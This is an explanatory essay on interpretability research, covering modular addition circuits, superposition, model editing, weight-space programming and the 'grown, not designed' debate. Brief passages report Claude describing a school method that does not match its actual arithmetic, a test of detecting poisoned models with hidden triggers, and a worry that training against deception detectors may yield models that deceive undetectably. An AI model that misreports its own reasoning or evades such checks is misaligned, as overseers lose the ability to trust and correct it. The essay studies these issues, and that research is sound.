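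Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two methods. They downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and examined each group's inputs together. In both networks, the inputs to a group formed the same flat disc of midpoints, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

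*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes both networks as using the same method, despite low-level differences. Each group of units favours answers at regular intervals (about four apart for a frequency of 15), and together the groups narrow the candidates to one answer.

The disc is good evidence that the two networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. But the networks' outputs differed measurably, since the Pizza network's confidence depended heavily on how far apart the two numbers were and the Clock network's did not. The dispute is partly about how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm, because both networks add on circles but a full account of the arithmetic might not fit both.

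This explanation doesn't fit every network that can add. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, which is true of the published examples but may make trained networks sound more uniform than they are.

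### Edges and curves

Researchers who study image networks had an easier start, because they already knew some of the mechanisms. People wrote edge detectors by hand long before networks learned them. The simplest gives three neighbouring pixels the weights −1, 0 and 1. Pixels with brightness 10, 10 and 10 produce 0, while 10, 10 and 200 produce 190. A Gabor filter is more elaborate, with parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the sides. As *Curve Detectors* notes, researchers widely agree that such filters often form in the first layer of trained convolutional networks. The engineer sets the filter size and supplies labels such as "bus", but doesn't specify that any filter should detect edges.

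Later layers combine many earlier outputs, and their weights rarely resemble anything familiar. *Zoom In* proposed describing these layers in terms of features, which are directions in a layer's activity, and circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them. A feature can be a single unit or a combination of several.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) tested such a description by using it to build part of a network. The project studied InceptionV1, a Google image network with units that respond to curves at particular angles. After working out how the network assembles curves from simpler shapes, one of the researchers wrote a short program that set the weights of a new network without copying the original values. The handmade units responded to artificial curves of many sizes and angles much as the trained ones did, but worked less well with colours and textures. The explanation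 therefore covered the main mechanism but missed some of what training had added.

Rebuilding a mechanism is a demanding test of an explanation, since a vague one doesn't give enough detail to set a weight. It also reverses the usual order of engineering. The researcher chose each weight in the copy for a reason, but he had learned the design from a network whose weights nobody had chosen that way.

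### More features than units

InceptionV1's curve detectors seemed to have gaps, with no unit for certain curves. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find some of the missing detectors. The network had these detectors, but they weren't apparent in any single unit.

The likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. For example, a layer with two units can represent three features as directions 120° apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only the first feature is present, the readings for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative ones into zero. If the first two are present together, each gives a reading of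 only 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as features seldom occur together.

It is efficient but hard to interpret. The first unit's value depends on all three features, so no single label fits it, and any weight attached to it affects all three. A language model may have far more features than units, and researchers can't list them in advance. This is one of the main reasons most mechanisms in large networks have not been worked out. Another is the labour involved. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words.

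### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They first trained a replacement for the model's hidden units, made up of 30 million features that are mostly inactive at any one time and often easier to interpret than the units themselves. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and discarded the weak connections. They then grouped similar features by hand and drew a diagram of the groups.

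For "36+59=", the diagram has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for "something near 36" and "something near 60", and arrives at a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

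When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately. The explanation would fit a person's calculation, but it is very weak evidence about the model's own mechanism.

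The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one citation of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The year before the journal began was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Nobody had asked for a component that helps with both sums and journal citations. Anthropic says that Claude "wasn't designed as a calculator", which is right about the mechanism, although the company presumably wants Claude's sums to be correct.

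Other language models show related structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line. They propose that these models add by the Clock method, but the dispute over much smaller networks is a reason for caution. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for the features from Anthropic's study in Llama 3.1 8B and found individual units that track the ones digit or the tens digit of a sum. This makes it less likely that the replacement features created the pattern, and it shows that some features can be found in individual units despite superposition.

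The mechanisms in larger models are less clear. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on adding long numbers, and all of them did worse as the numbers got longer. Some mistakes came from misaligning the two numbers. Others came from carrying when two digits add up to 9, or failing to carry when they add up to 10. Together, these two kinds of error made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A model that gets each of these borderline carries wrong 1% of the time has about a 61% chance of getting fifty in a row right.

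The shifting errors often recurred at regular intervals as the numbers got longer, perhaps because some models process several digits as one token. If so, a decision about how to split up text caused an unintended fault in arithmetic.

### Whose story is it?

Lindsey and colleagues say their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. They also call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Someone who sorts features into a dozen labelled groups has many chances to find a tidy explanation, and may prefer it to a messier but more accurate one.

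The main safeguard is to change the network and measure the effect. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed a step for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, and the answer became Sacramento. They had fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects. If "Texas" had been only a convenient name for features that did something else, they would have had little reason to expect Sacramento.

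The results also sometimes contradicted the researchers' expectations. They found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were already active before Claude began a line of rhyming verse. They had expected it to write one word at a time and find a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led to a line ending in "habit", and adding a "green" feature led to one ending in "green". In about half of the poems, though, they found no such features, either because Claude hadn't planned a rhyme or because their tool had missed the features.

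These tests have limits. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, the method guarantees some of the effects on features in earlier layers, so those effects confirm nothing. The researchers rely most on changes in the model's final output. Even then, an intervention can show that a component matters without showing that the description is complete or the only one that fits. For example, deleting frequencies doesn't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because both algorithms use them.

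Automation hasn't solved the labelling problem either. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to group and name the features for about 200 addition prompts. The labels mostly referred to individual digits or were as vague as "numeric context", and almost none identified a step in the arithmetic. On this task, producing a tidy account of the mechanism still depends on people who know what to look for.

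### Where the circles came from

The case for modular addition is stronger, because researchers can partly explain why training produces circles. The task doesn't require them. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) describes another set of weights that adds correctly without relying on a few frequencies. It argues that training favours the frequencies because gradient descent tends towards wide margins, which is also why it puts a line midway between red and blue dots.

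The frequencies a network ends up with depend largely on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that in two-layer networks the frequencies compete within each hidden unit. The winner depends on how strong each frequency is in the random starting weights and how well its phases line up.

Nanda and colleagues chose the task, the architecture and the weight decay, and they intended the network to add. They didn't specify the circles, the use of the identities or the five frequencies. A mechanism can therefore be orderly and explainable in detail even though nobody specified it. In Gromov's experiments, the network he wrote and the one he trained differ most clearly in their phases, which follow his rule exactly in the written network and only approximately in the trained one.

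## Writing or steering weights on purpose

Gromov could write down weights for modular addition because he had a formula for it, and the XOR network could be written by hand because counting solves XOR. Writing weights on purpose requires a procedure that solves the task and a way to turn each step into weights. For transformers, a compiler can do this conversion automatically.

### Programs compiled into a transformer

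RASP, a programming language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021, contains only operations that a transformer can carry out. *Select* picks the positions in a text that each position should draw on, and *aggregate* averages some quantity over them. Together they do the work of attention. Other instructions change the numbers at one position at a time, as hidden units do. In simplified notation, this program computes what share of the tokens so far are opening brackets:

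is_open = 1 for "[", otherwise 0

so_far = select(this position and all earlier ones)

share = aggregate(so_far, is_open)

For the tokens "[", "a", "[" and "b", is_open is 1, 0, 1 and 0, and share is 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5.

In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives every variable its own place in the list of numbers that represents a token. In this example, the compiler sets the attention weights so that all positions so far get equal scores, and sets the value weights so that the average of is_open ends up in the place for share.

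Some programs need to read from exactly one position, which ordinary attention does badly. Each position's share of the attention is proportional to e raised to its score, so if two positions score 1 and 0, the first gets only 73%. Tracr therefore multiplies the scores by a large number. Multiplying by 10, for example, raises the first position's share to 99.995%.

The weights of a compiled network are specified in the strict sense, since someone wrote the program and each number follows from it by the compiler's rules. Lindner and colleagues wanted such networks as test cases for interpretability methods, because researchers can check a method's findings against a mechanism they already know. But a compiled network does only what its program does, and nobody has a RASP program that can continue a paragraph sensibly.

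### Changing one fact

Training sets nearly all of a language model's weights, but people can overwrite some of them afterwards. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, short for rank-one model editing, to change a single fact. They treated a layer of hidden units as a memory. When a text mentions the Space Needle, the units produce a characteristic list of numbers k, the key. A grid of weights W turns the key into another list, the value, which helps make "Seattle" a likely continuation. To put the tower in Paris, ROME changes W so that the same key produces a new value v. The smallest change that does this is

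change in W = (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

which moves each row of W by a multiple of k.

Suppose one row of W is (3, 1) and the key is (1, 0), so the row outputs 3. To make it output 7, the edit changes the row to (7, 1). The output for a subject with the key (0, 1) is still 1, but the output for a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) rises from 2.6 to 5. The edit changes the output for other subjects in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the edited one. ROME's full formula reduces the change for keys that are common in ordinary text, but the output for a key that closely resembles the edited one still changes.

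A person specifies the new fact, and once v is known, the formula explains the change to W. But ROME finds v by gradient descent, adjusting it until the model outputs "Paris", and nobody can say why v contains those particular numbers.

Later studies found gaps and side effects. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, but Roi Cohen and colleagues reported in 2023 that editing methods often failed to make such related changes. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues made many edits in a row and found that the model gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then suddenly broke down. They later traced the sudden breakdowns to a detail of ROME's code, so those breakdowns may not reflect a flaw in the idea itself. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where tests had located a fact was a poor guide to which layer to edit, so a successful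 edit is weak evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

### Breakout without training

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could read, write and edit the weights of other networks without gradient descent. They called this weight-space programming. A person describes in ordinary language what a network should do, and Astra produces the values of its weights.

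Their most striking example was a network of 20,486 weights that plays a miniature version of Breakout, the video game in which a player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. Astra wrote the weights in one reply, without running any code. The network scored 517, while one with the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London started checking these claims the next day. Their three runs, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), produced Breakout networks that scored 514, 550 and 307. They also asked Astra for networks for two versions of the game they had made up, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. A network Astra had written for the normal game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these, but the networks it wrote for the altered games averaged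 515 on both, so Astra can't simply have reproduced a Breakout network from its training data.

The comparison with training is much less impressive than it looks, because Goworek and colleagues didn't retrain the MIT baseline and think it was probably weak. They cite a 2024 study in which a tuned version of the same learning method scored about 679 on this game, though its scores may have been counted differently. Results on other games were mixed. On Seaquest, Astra's networks scored 26 in the replication, about half of MIT's single result of 53.

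### A program stored as weights

Only 815 of the Breakout network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses 6 of its 32 first-layer units. Two of these units detect the ball's direction. The other four compute where the ball will come down, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and the second layer moves the paddle to that spot. The network uses no information about the bricks.

Many of its weights are in the hundreds, and the largest are 1,000. In a network trained on the same game, nearly every weight is non-zero, the median size is 0.08 and the largest is below 9. Large weights turn a gradual response into a switch, much as Tracr's large scores do. For example, ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or less and 1 when x is at least 0.001.

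Goworek and colleagues then had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's leading public model, separately translate the network back into Python code. The models could analyse the weights but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested, and both models' descriptions matched the design Astra had given when it wrote the weights. When the same method was used on bad networks, the resulting programs reproduced their mistakes.

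OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from July 2026 could write a good strategy as Python code but not as weights. In Breakout, Opus 5's program scored 580 and its network about 31. Astra's networks score half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Writing weights therefore seems to be a second step after writing a program, and for now the program plays better. Andreas Maier, one of several early critics, likewise described writing weights as compiling a hand-designed program.

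The person who asked for the network intended it to play well but chose none of its 815 weights, much like someone who trains a network. Astra chose them and gave reasons, and two independent analyses confirmed that the network works as described. The weights are therefore specified as fully as Tracr's if an AI system can count as the "someone" in the definition. If only people count, they are found weights with unusually good documentation. Either way, a person can look up what a given weight is for, which matters more for repairing or checking the network than who chose the number.

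### A network that steers a tractor

Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, tried the method on a real machine, a harder test than a game on a ten-by-ten grid. His network has 253 weights and sets how fast a tractor's front wheels turn left or right, based on the path ahead, the wheel angle and its own last four commands. Reinforcement learning had trained it for a simulated tractor whose steering began to respond after 0.2 seconds. The research tractor's steering takes 0.45 seconds to begin responding and then responds more slowly, so the network needed repair.

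Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each got the tractor's equations, an outline of control theory and 25 simulated tests. Both repaired the network, and both also wrote a working controller starting with all 253 parameters set to zero. An evolutionary search with the same starting point and number of tests didn't find one. Gradient descent produced a more accurate controller but needed far more simulation. All the written controllers steered the real tractor without anyone intervening. Their errors were of the same order as those of pure pursuit, a standard method that steers towards a point further along the path.

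The feedback was important because Fable only occasionally repaired the network without simulation. Oksanen ran one session for each combination of model and starting network, so we don't know how often the method works.

The controllers that the models wrote, starting with all weights at zero, used few weights and had a textbook structure in which one control rule sets the target for the next. Engineers have written down how to steer vehicles, and programmers have done the same for bouncing balls, so in both cases the models had existing reasoning to translate into weights.

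### Handwritten digits and science questions

Recognising handwriting has no comparable set of rules. Under the same conditions as for Breakout, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that classifies handwritten digits. It wrote detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and then matched these against several imagined versions of each digit:

| Classifier | Correct on 10,000 test images |
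|---|---|
| Network that Astra wrote (average of three) | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Network of the same architecture, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

The written networks recognised most 0s and 1s but at most 23% of 9s. Guessing would get 10% right, so vague knowledge of what digits look like helps somewhat. However, Astra was at a disadvantage in this comparison, both because there is no short program for recognising a 9 and because it couldn't see any images. The middle method contains ten average images of 784 pixels each. Those 7,840 numbers come straight from the data, and nobody could produce them from memory, however skilled they were at writing weights.

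A test of factual knowledge partly separates the two handicaps, because large language models have plenty of facts to write down. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three such models to write networks that answer four-option school science questions. The models had only ten example questions, but they could run code, write their own practice questions and inspect failures.

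None of the three built a transformer when they were free to choose the architecture. They all wrote facts as sentences and compiled each sentence into one row of a mostly empty table. For each answer option, the network multiplies how well each fact matches the question by how well it matches the option, then picks the fact with the highest product. For "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?", the row for "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" gives "hollow bones" a score of 70, and no other option scores above 22.

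| Network | Source of the weights | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer | Gradient descent on 3,358 questions | 29.8% |
| Two-layer transformer | Written by Opus 5.5 | 36.1% |
| Table of facts | Written by Opus 5.5 and revised over five generations | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model | Pretraining, then gradient descent on the 3,358 questions | 82.1% |

Writing the weights worked better than training from scratch, because a few thousand questions are too few to learn science from. It worked much worse than pretraining on a large body of text. The models that wrote the tables could presumably have answered most of the questions themselves, but they had to write what they knew as thousands of separate statements. Most of what lets a language model answer an unexpected question doesn't come in that form.

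The table is easy to correct, though. Deleting a line changed about one answer out of 3,530 on average. The same facts did worse in a transformer, where a simple keyword search over the sentences beat it. Ok and Lee attribute this to overlapping keys, which also make ROME's edits spill over.

### Repairing language models

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra changed 131,072 of the model's roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016%, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Qwen had been repeating the same fragments of reasoning until it ran out of space, and 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra found and adjusted a direction in the weights of two layers that was associated with the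 repetition, and the share of answers reaching the limit fell to 33.1%.

So the share of answers that finished rose by about 60 percentage points, more than enough to account for the 40-point gain in accuracy. The edit removed an obstacle to an ability that pretraining had already produced. It also helped Qwen follow instructions, raising its score on one test from 21% to 62.3%. A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely got stuck, brought no significant improvement. Its algebra mistakes had no single cause that an edit could remove.

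Astra also arrived at the repair by testing its ideas on mathematics problems, not just by reading a list of numbers and seeing the fault. Inc. Russia puts the successful session at about 20.3 hours. Matthew Honnibal, another critic, pointed out that every experiment on language models used Python, and that only three of MIT's experiments worked from raw weights alone. Curtis Pyke found that the gain shrinks sharply when Qwen chooses its tokens under different settings. Oksanen mentions a later study in which an ordinary optimisation method, based on the published logs of Astra's work, outdid the repair with fewer runs of the network. Choosing the numbers therefore didn't require a language model, though Astra may deserve credit for finding where to look.

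Edits that teach a new task can be accurate but brittle. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four leading models sixteen examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and had them edit a small Qwen model to perform it. The edits the models finished averaged between 88% and 93% accuracy over six tasks, compared with between 86% and 88% for ordinary fine-tuning.

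The editing models often used a hidden unit as ROME does, with a key that recognises the prompt's format and a value that supplies the task. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question, the accuracy of Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, compared with 48% for a fine-tuned network with a similarly simple change. Telling the editing model in advance that its edits would be scored on several wordings raised average accuracy across them from 32% to 78%, but somewhat lowered accuracy on the original wording. An engineer who specifies a key for one wording may therefore get a key that does not generalise to others.

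Some edits also seriously damaged the edited model's other abilities. In a variant without labelled answers, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote circuits for two arithmetic tasks that were right on every unseen number. One of them raised the edited model's perplexity (e raised to the average cross-entropy loss) on ordinary text to 752,686, so the model could no longer predict English.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, put these skills into one benchmark of 42 tasks. The score for an edit starts from how much of the possible improvement it achieves, then falls if the network gets worse at other things. A 10% loss elsewhere cuts the score by 20%. The maximum is 1:

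| Task | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read what a network does or contains | 10 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Write a network from zeros | 6 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repair a network | 13 | 0.404 | 0.571 (on 9 tasks) |
| Tell impossible edits from hard ones | 5 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compress a network without data | 8 | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Opus 5.5 scored 0.492 on impossible edits, about what guessing would give. It could not tell a blocked skill, like Qwen's mathematics, from one the network never had. Marasini and colleagues score suspected rule-breaking as zero until a person reviews it, so all the scores are lower bounds. For half of the tasks, their reference solution also relies on access that the tested models don't have, such as being able to fit the edit by gradient descent. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect limits on what anyone can work out from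 weights alone.

### Reading weights that nobody wrote

If a model edits weights by understanding them, it should also be able to identify what an unfamiliar network does. In the Turing Institute's replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 identified the game for every trained network, and their accuracy fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights. But Sean Goedecke showed that a person can do much the same with a few lines of code. Training leaves larger weights on the squares where objects appear, so a heat map of the first layer shows Breakout's paddle as a row along the bottom.

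Goworek and colleagues tested Astra on networks trained for new games. In one game, the player whacks moles in nine holes by standing still on them. Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but described stepping on a mole as enough to collect it. In another game, it described the layout almost perfectly but missed that a spaceship was firing the bullets. Layout is visible in the first layer, while rules like these depend on how several layers work together.

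Image networks gave similar results. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks as text. It recognised one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, and separated the outputs for vehicles from those for animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, it still found the two groups but named the classes in their usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also said that a network trained on satellite images, which was over 99% accurate, had been trained on animal photographs. These were mostly single runs with one model, but reordering the outputs is a good test because it changes which class each output stands for without changing the network's structure.

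Neel Nanda, who led the work on circles in modular addition, thinks Astra is surprisingly good at old-fashioned interpretability research and sees nothing stranger in the results. The evidence supports him. Astra and Opus 5.5 could translate the written Breakout network perfectly because its weights were written from a program. In trained networks, they recovered the parts that happen to be laid out plainly. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra which of two small language models had been poisoned during training, it was right ten times out of ten, but it never identified the phrase that triggered the bad behaviour.

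### Training with most weights at zero

Engineers can instead let training find the weights but restrict it so that the result is easier to read. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every grid to zero, gradually raising the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

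For each of twenty simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it alone, with every other component held at its average value. These parts were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers with the same loss. One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the part that does this uses nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Attention then uses the first unit to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. In RASP, this would be a select followed by an aggregate.

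Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and it closely resembles the bracket program at the beginning of this section. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Knowing this, the researchers could predict that the model would make mistakes on longer lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the circuit correctly treats the list as nested. Among twenty tokens, they give only 0.1, so the circuit misses the nesting. The model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

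The engineers specified how many weights should be zero and intended the network to be readable, but the averaging method was a by-product. The restriction made this method visible, but the engineers might not have chosen it themselves. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary networks.

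Gao and colleagues say these sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the best models. The team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. According to t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, Gao says the model is at most on the level of GPT-1, from 2018, though nobody had compared them directly. Even at this size, a researcher needed about a day to explain one circuit. The team has also begun training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer, which might help explain the networks people actually use.

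### Choosing where a network learns

In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced another restriction, gradient routing, which applies to the gradient. The engineer labels some training examples and decides which weights they may change. For these examples, the whole network still produces the output, but backpropagation passes the gradient only to the chosen weights.

Suppose a network's output for a dangerous biology question is a + b, both weights start at 1, and the correct output is 6. Ordinary gradient descent raises both weights to 3. If the engineer lets training on such questions change only b, training ends at a = 1 and b = 5. She can then delete b, leaving a at the value it had before the network saw the question. After ordinary training, deleting b would leave a at 3, which retains part of what the network learned.

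In a large network, the engineer still doesn't choose the values in the reserved part or know how they work. She specifies only where the knowledge goes, which is enough if she plans to remove it. Cloud and colleagues also found that the method can work when only some of the relevant examples have labels. Once a part of the network has begun to handle a subject, what the network learns about that subject from unlabelled examples tends to be stored there too. This matters because nobody can label every sentence about pathogens in trillions of tokens.

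Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to control learning in much finer detail. Its 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes examining what each training example would change in a model and accepting only some of the changes. The company calls this intentional design and says it doesn't plan to write networks by hand. In its example, training on many texts that solve mathematics problems in the style of a pirate makes a model better at mathematics and also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to divide the gradient among features with labels such as mathematics or pirate speech, so that a developer could keep the mathematics and reject the pirate speech.

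Deleting the pirate part of each gradient fails because training can lower the loss another way. The same thing happens in the two-weight network from the section on backpropagation, where the loss is zero whenever w₁ × w₂ = 0.5. If an engineer holds w₁ at 0.5, gradient descent moves w₂ to 1 and the network still learns the same output. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this by not working against backpropagation, but the essay doesn't describe them in enough detail to check that claim.

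The essay gives little evidence for such a large ambition. It reports that one technique reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, but it gives no error rates. It also says that current techniques handle only relatively simple behaviours and that developers could solve the pirate problem in other ways. One is inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues used to stop a model from learning to speak Spanish. That method needs only one added sentence per example and no access to the weights, so Goodfire would have to show that its approach works where such simple methods fail, ideally on side effects that nobody had anticipated.

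Using interpretability during training also has a drawback. If developers train a model until a tool stops detecting deception, the model may have become honest, or it may deceive in a way the tool can't detect. Goodfire suggests using some tools for training and keeping different ones for the final check. But the essay acknowledges that the most successful tools so far all rest on the same assumption about how networks represent things, so a model that evades one might evade the others too.

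## Judging the claim that neural networks are grown, not designed

Goodfire wants to give developers more control over what a network learns because ordinary training gives them so little. Other people go further and conclude that nobody designs these networks at all. Yudkowsky and Soares called a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Grown, Not Crafted". On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 2* contrasts modern AI with traditional handcrafted software. *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* gives Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of handcrafted software. Yudkowsky and Soares write that its engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant, because they wouldn't have added a part without knowing what it did.

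Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a milder claim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), where he quotes a favorite saying of his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but can't predict a plant's exact shape. Developers likewise choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms emerge from these. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg makes a similar comparison with someone who waters and weeds a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

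Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who campaigns for a pause in AI development, prefers "found" to "grown". In *AI is found, not designed*, she argues that engineers craft only the process that searches the space of possible weights for a capable mind. "Found" suits trained weights because nobody could have said beforehand what they should be. Being in a space of possibilities is not enough to make something found, since the space of all possible texts contains *Emma*, which Jane Austen wrote.

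The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati called large trained models undesigned in Communications of the ACM (2022). He predicted that studying them would become a kind of natural science, in which researchers observe what a system can do and remove parts to see what changes. He contrasted this with civil engineering, where engineers would not celebrate learning that their bridge did something they hadn't designed it to do.

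### An artefact with a purpose

One objection to the "grown" metaphor is that companies make chatbots deliberately and sell them for a purpose. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, agrees that chatbots are human artefacts but doesn't think this refutes the metaphor. We say that farmers grow plants as well as that plants grow, so calling a chatbot "grown" doesn't rule out a human maker.

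Trott has reservations about the metaphor because it doesn't explain what people fail to understand. He describes two gaps. Language models acquire abilities that nobody trained them for directly, and people who know the value of every weight still don't know how the weights produce the behaviour. He imagines training a machine of cogs and levers to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes, then discovering that it has learned to drive. He would rather describe these gaps plainly than rely on the metaphor, which seems wise, since people can argue about the metaphor at length without discussing neural networks.

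Whether the reply succeeds depends on what "designed" means. The table shows whether it is true that people did not design each part of an ordinary chatbot:

| Part of the chatbot | If "designed" means specified | If it means specified or intended | If it also covers by-products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight values | Mostly true | Mostly true | False |
| Mechanisms | Mostly true | Mostly true | False |
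| Ordinary behaviour, such as answering in the user's language | Mostly true | False | False |
| Side effects, such as ChatGPT's goblins | True | True | False |

In the last column, the reply holds in every case, but only because "designed" is used so loosely that it would also apply to a tailor's scraps. In the middle column, the reply holds only for ordinary behaviour, so it doesn't refute Amodei's claim, which is about mechanisms. The claim in Elmore's subtitle, that companies don't program AI at all, goes too far if it covers behaviour, because developers write example answers and rewards to get particular behaviour and usually succeed.

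Kambhampati's own standard was whether engineers had designed a system "with a specific purpose in mind". By that standard, it was fair to doubt that GPT-3 was designed, because OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The doubt is less fair for later chatbots, which developers train further to answer questions, write code and refuse certain requests.

Calling a whole system "grown" or "designed" can also hide who did what. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself MechaHitler. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that understanding the episode depends on whether you think the builders told Grok to do this or realise that AIs are grown. Each account seems partly right. xAI blamed instructions it had given the chatbot, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Someone wrote those instructions,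 and MechaHitler was a by-product of them.

### From weights to danger

The people who call networks grown or found usually want to establish more than how the weights came about. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody chose the weights or the mechanisms.
2. So nobody understands how the network works.
3. So nobody can reliably predict what it will do.
4. So a sufficiently powerful network may do great harm that nobody intended.

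The opening premise is true of ordinary trained networks, except for weights that engineers fixed and mechanisms they built into the architecture. But it doesn't follow that nobody understands these networks. Nobody chose the circles in the network that adds modulo 113, yet Nanda and colleagues worked out what the circles do.

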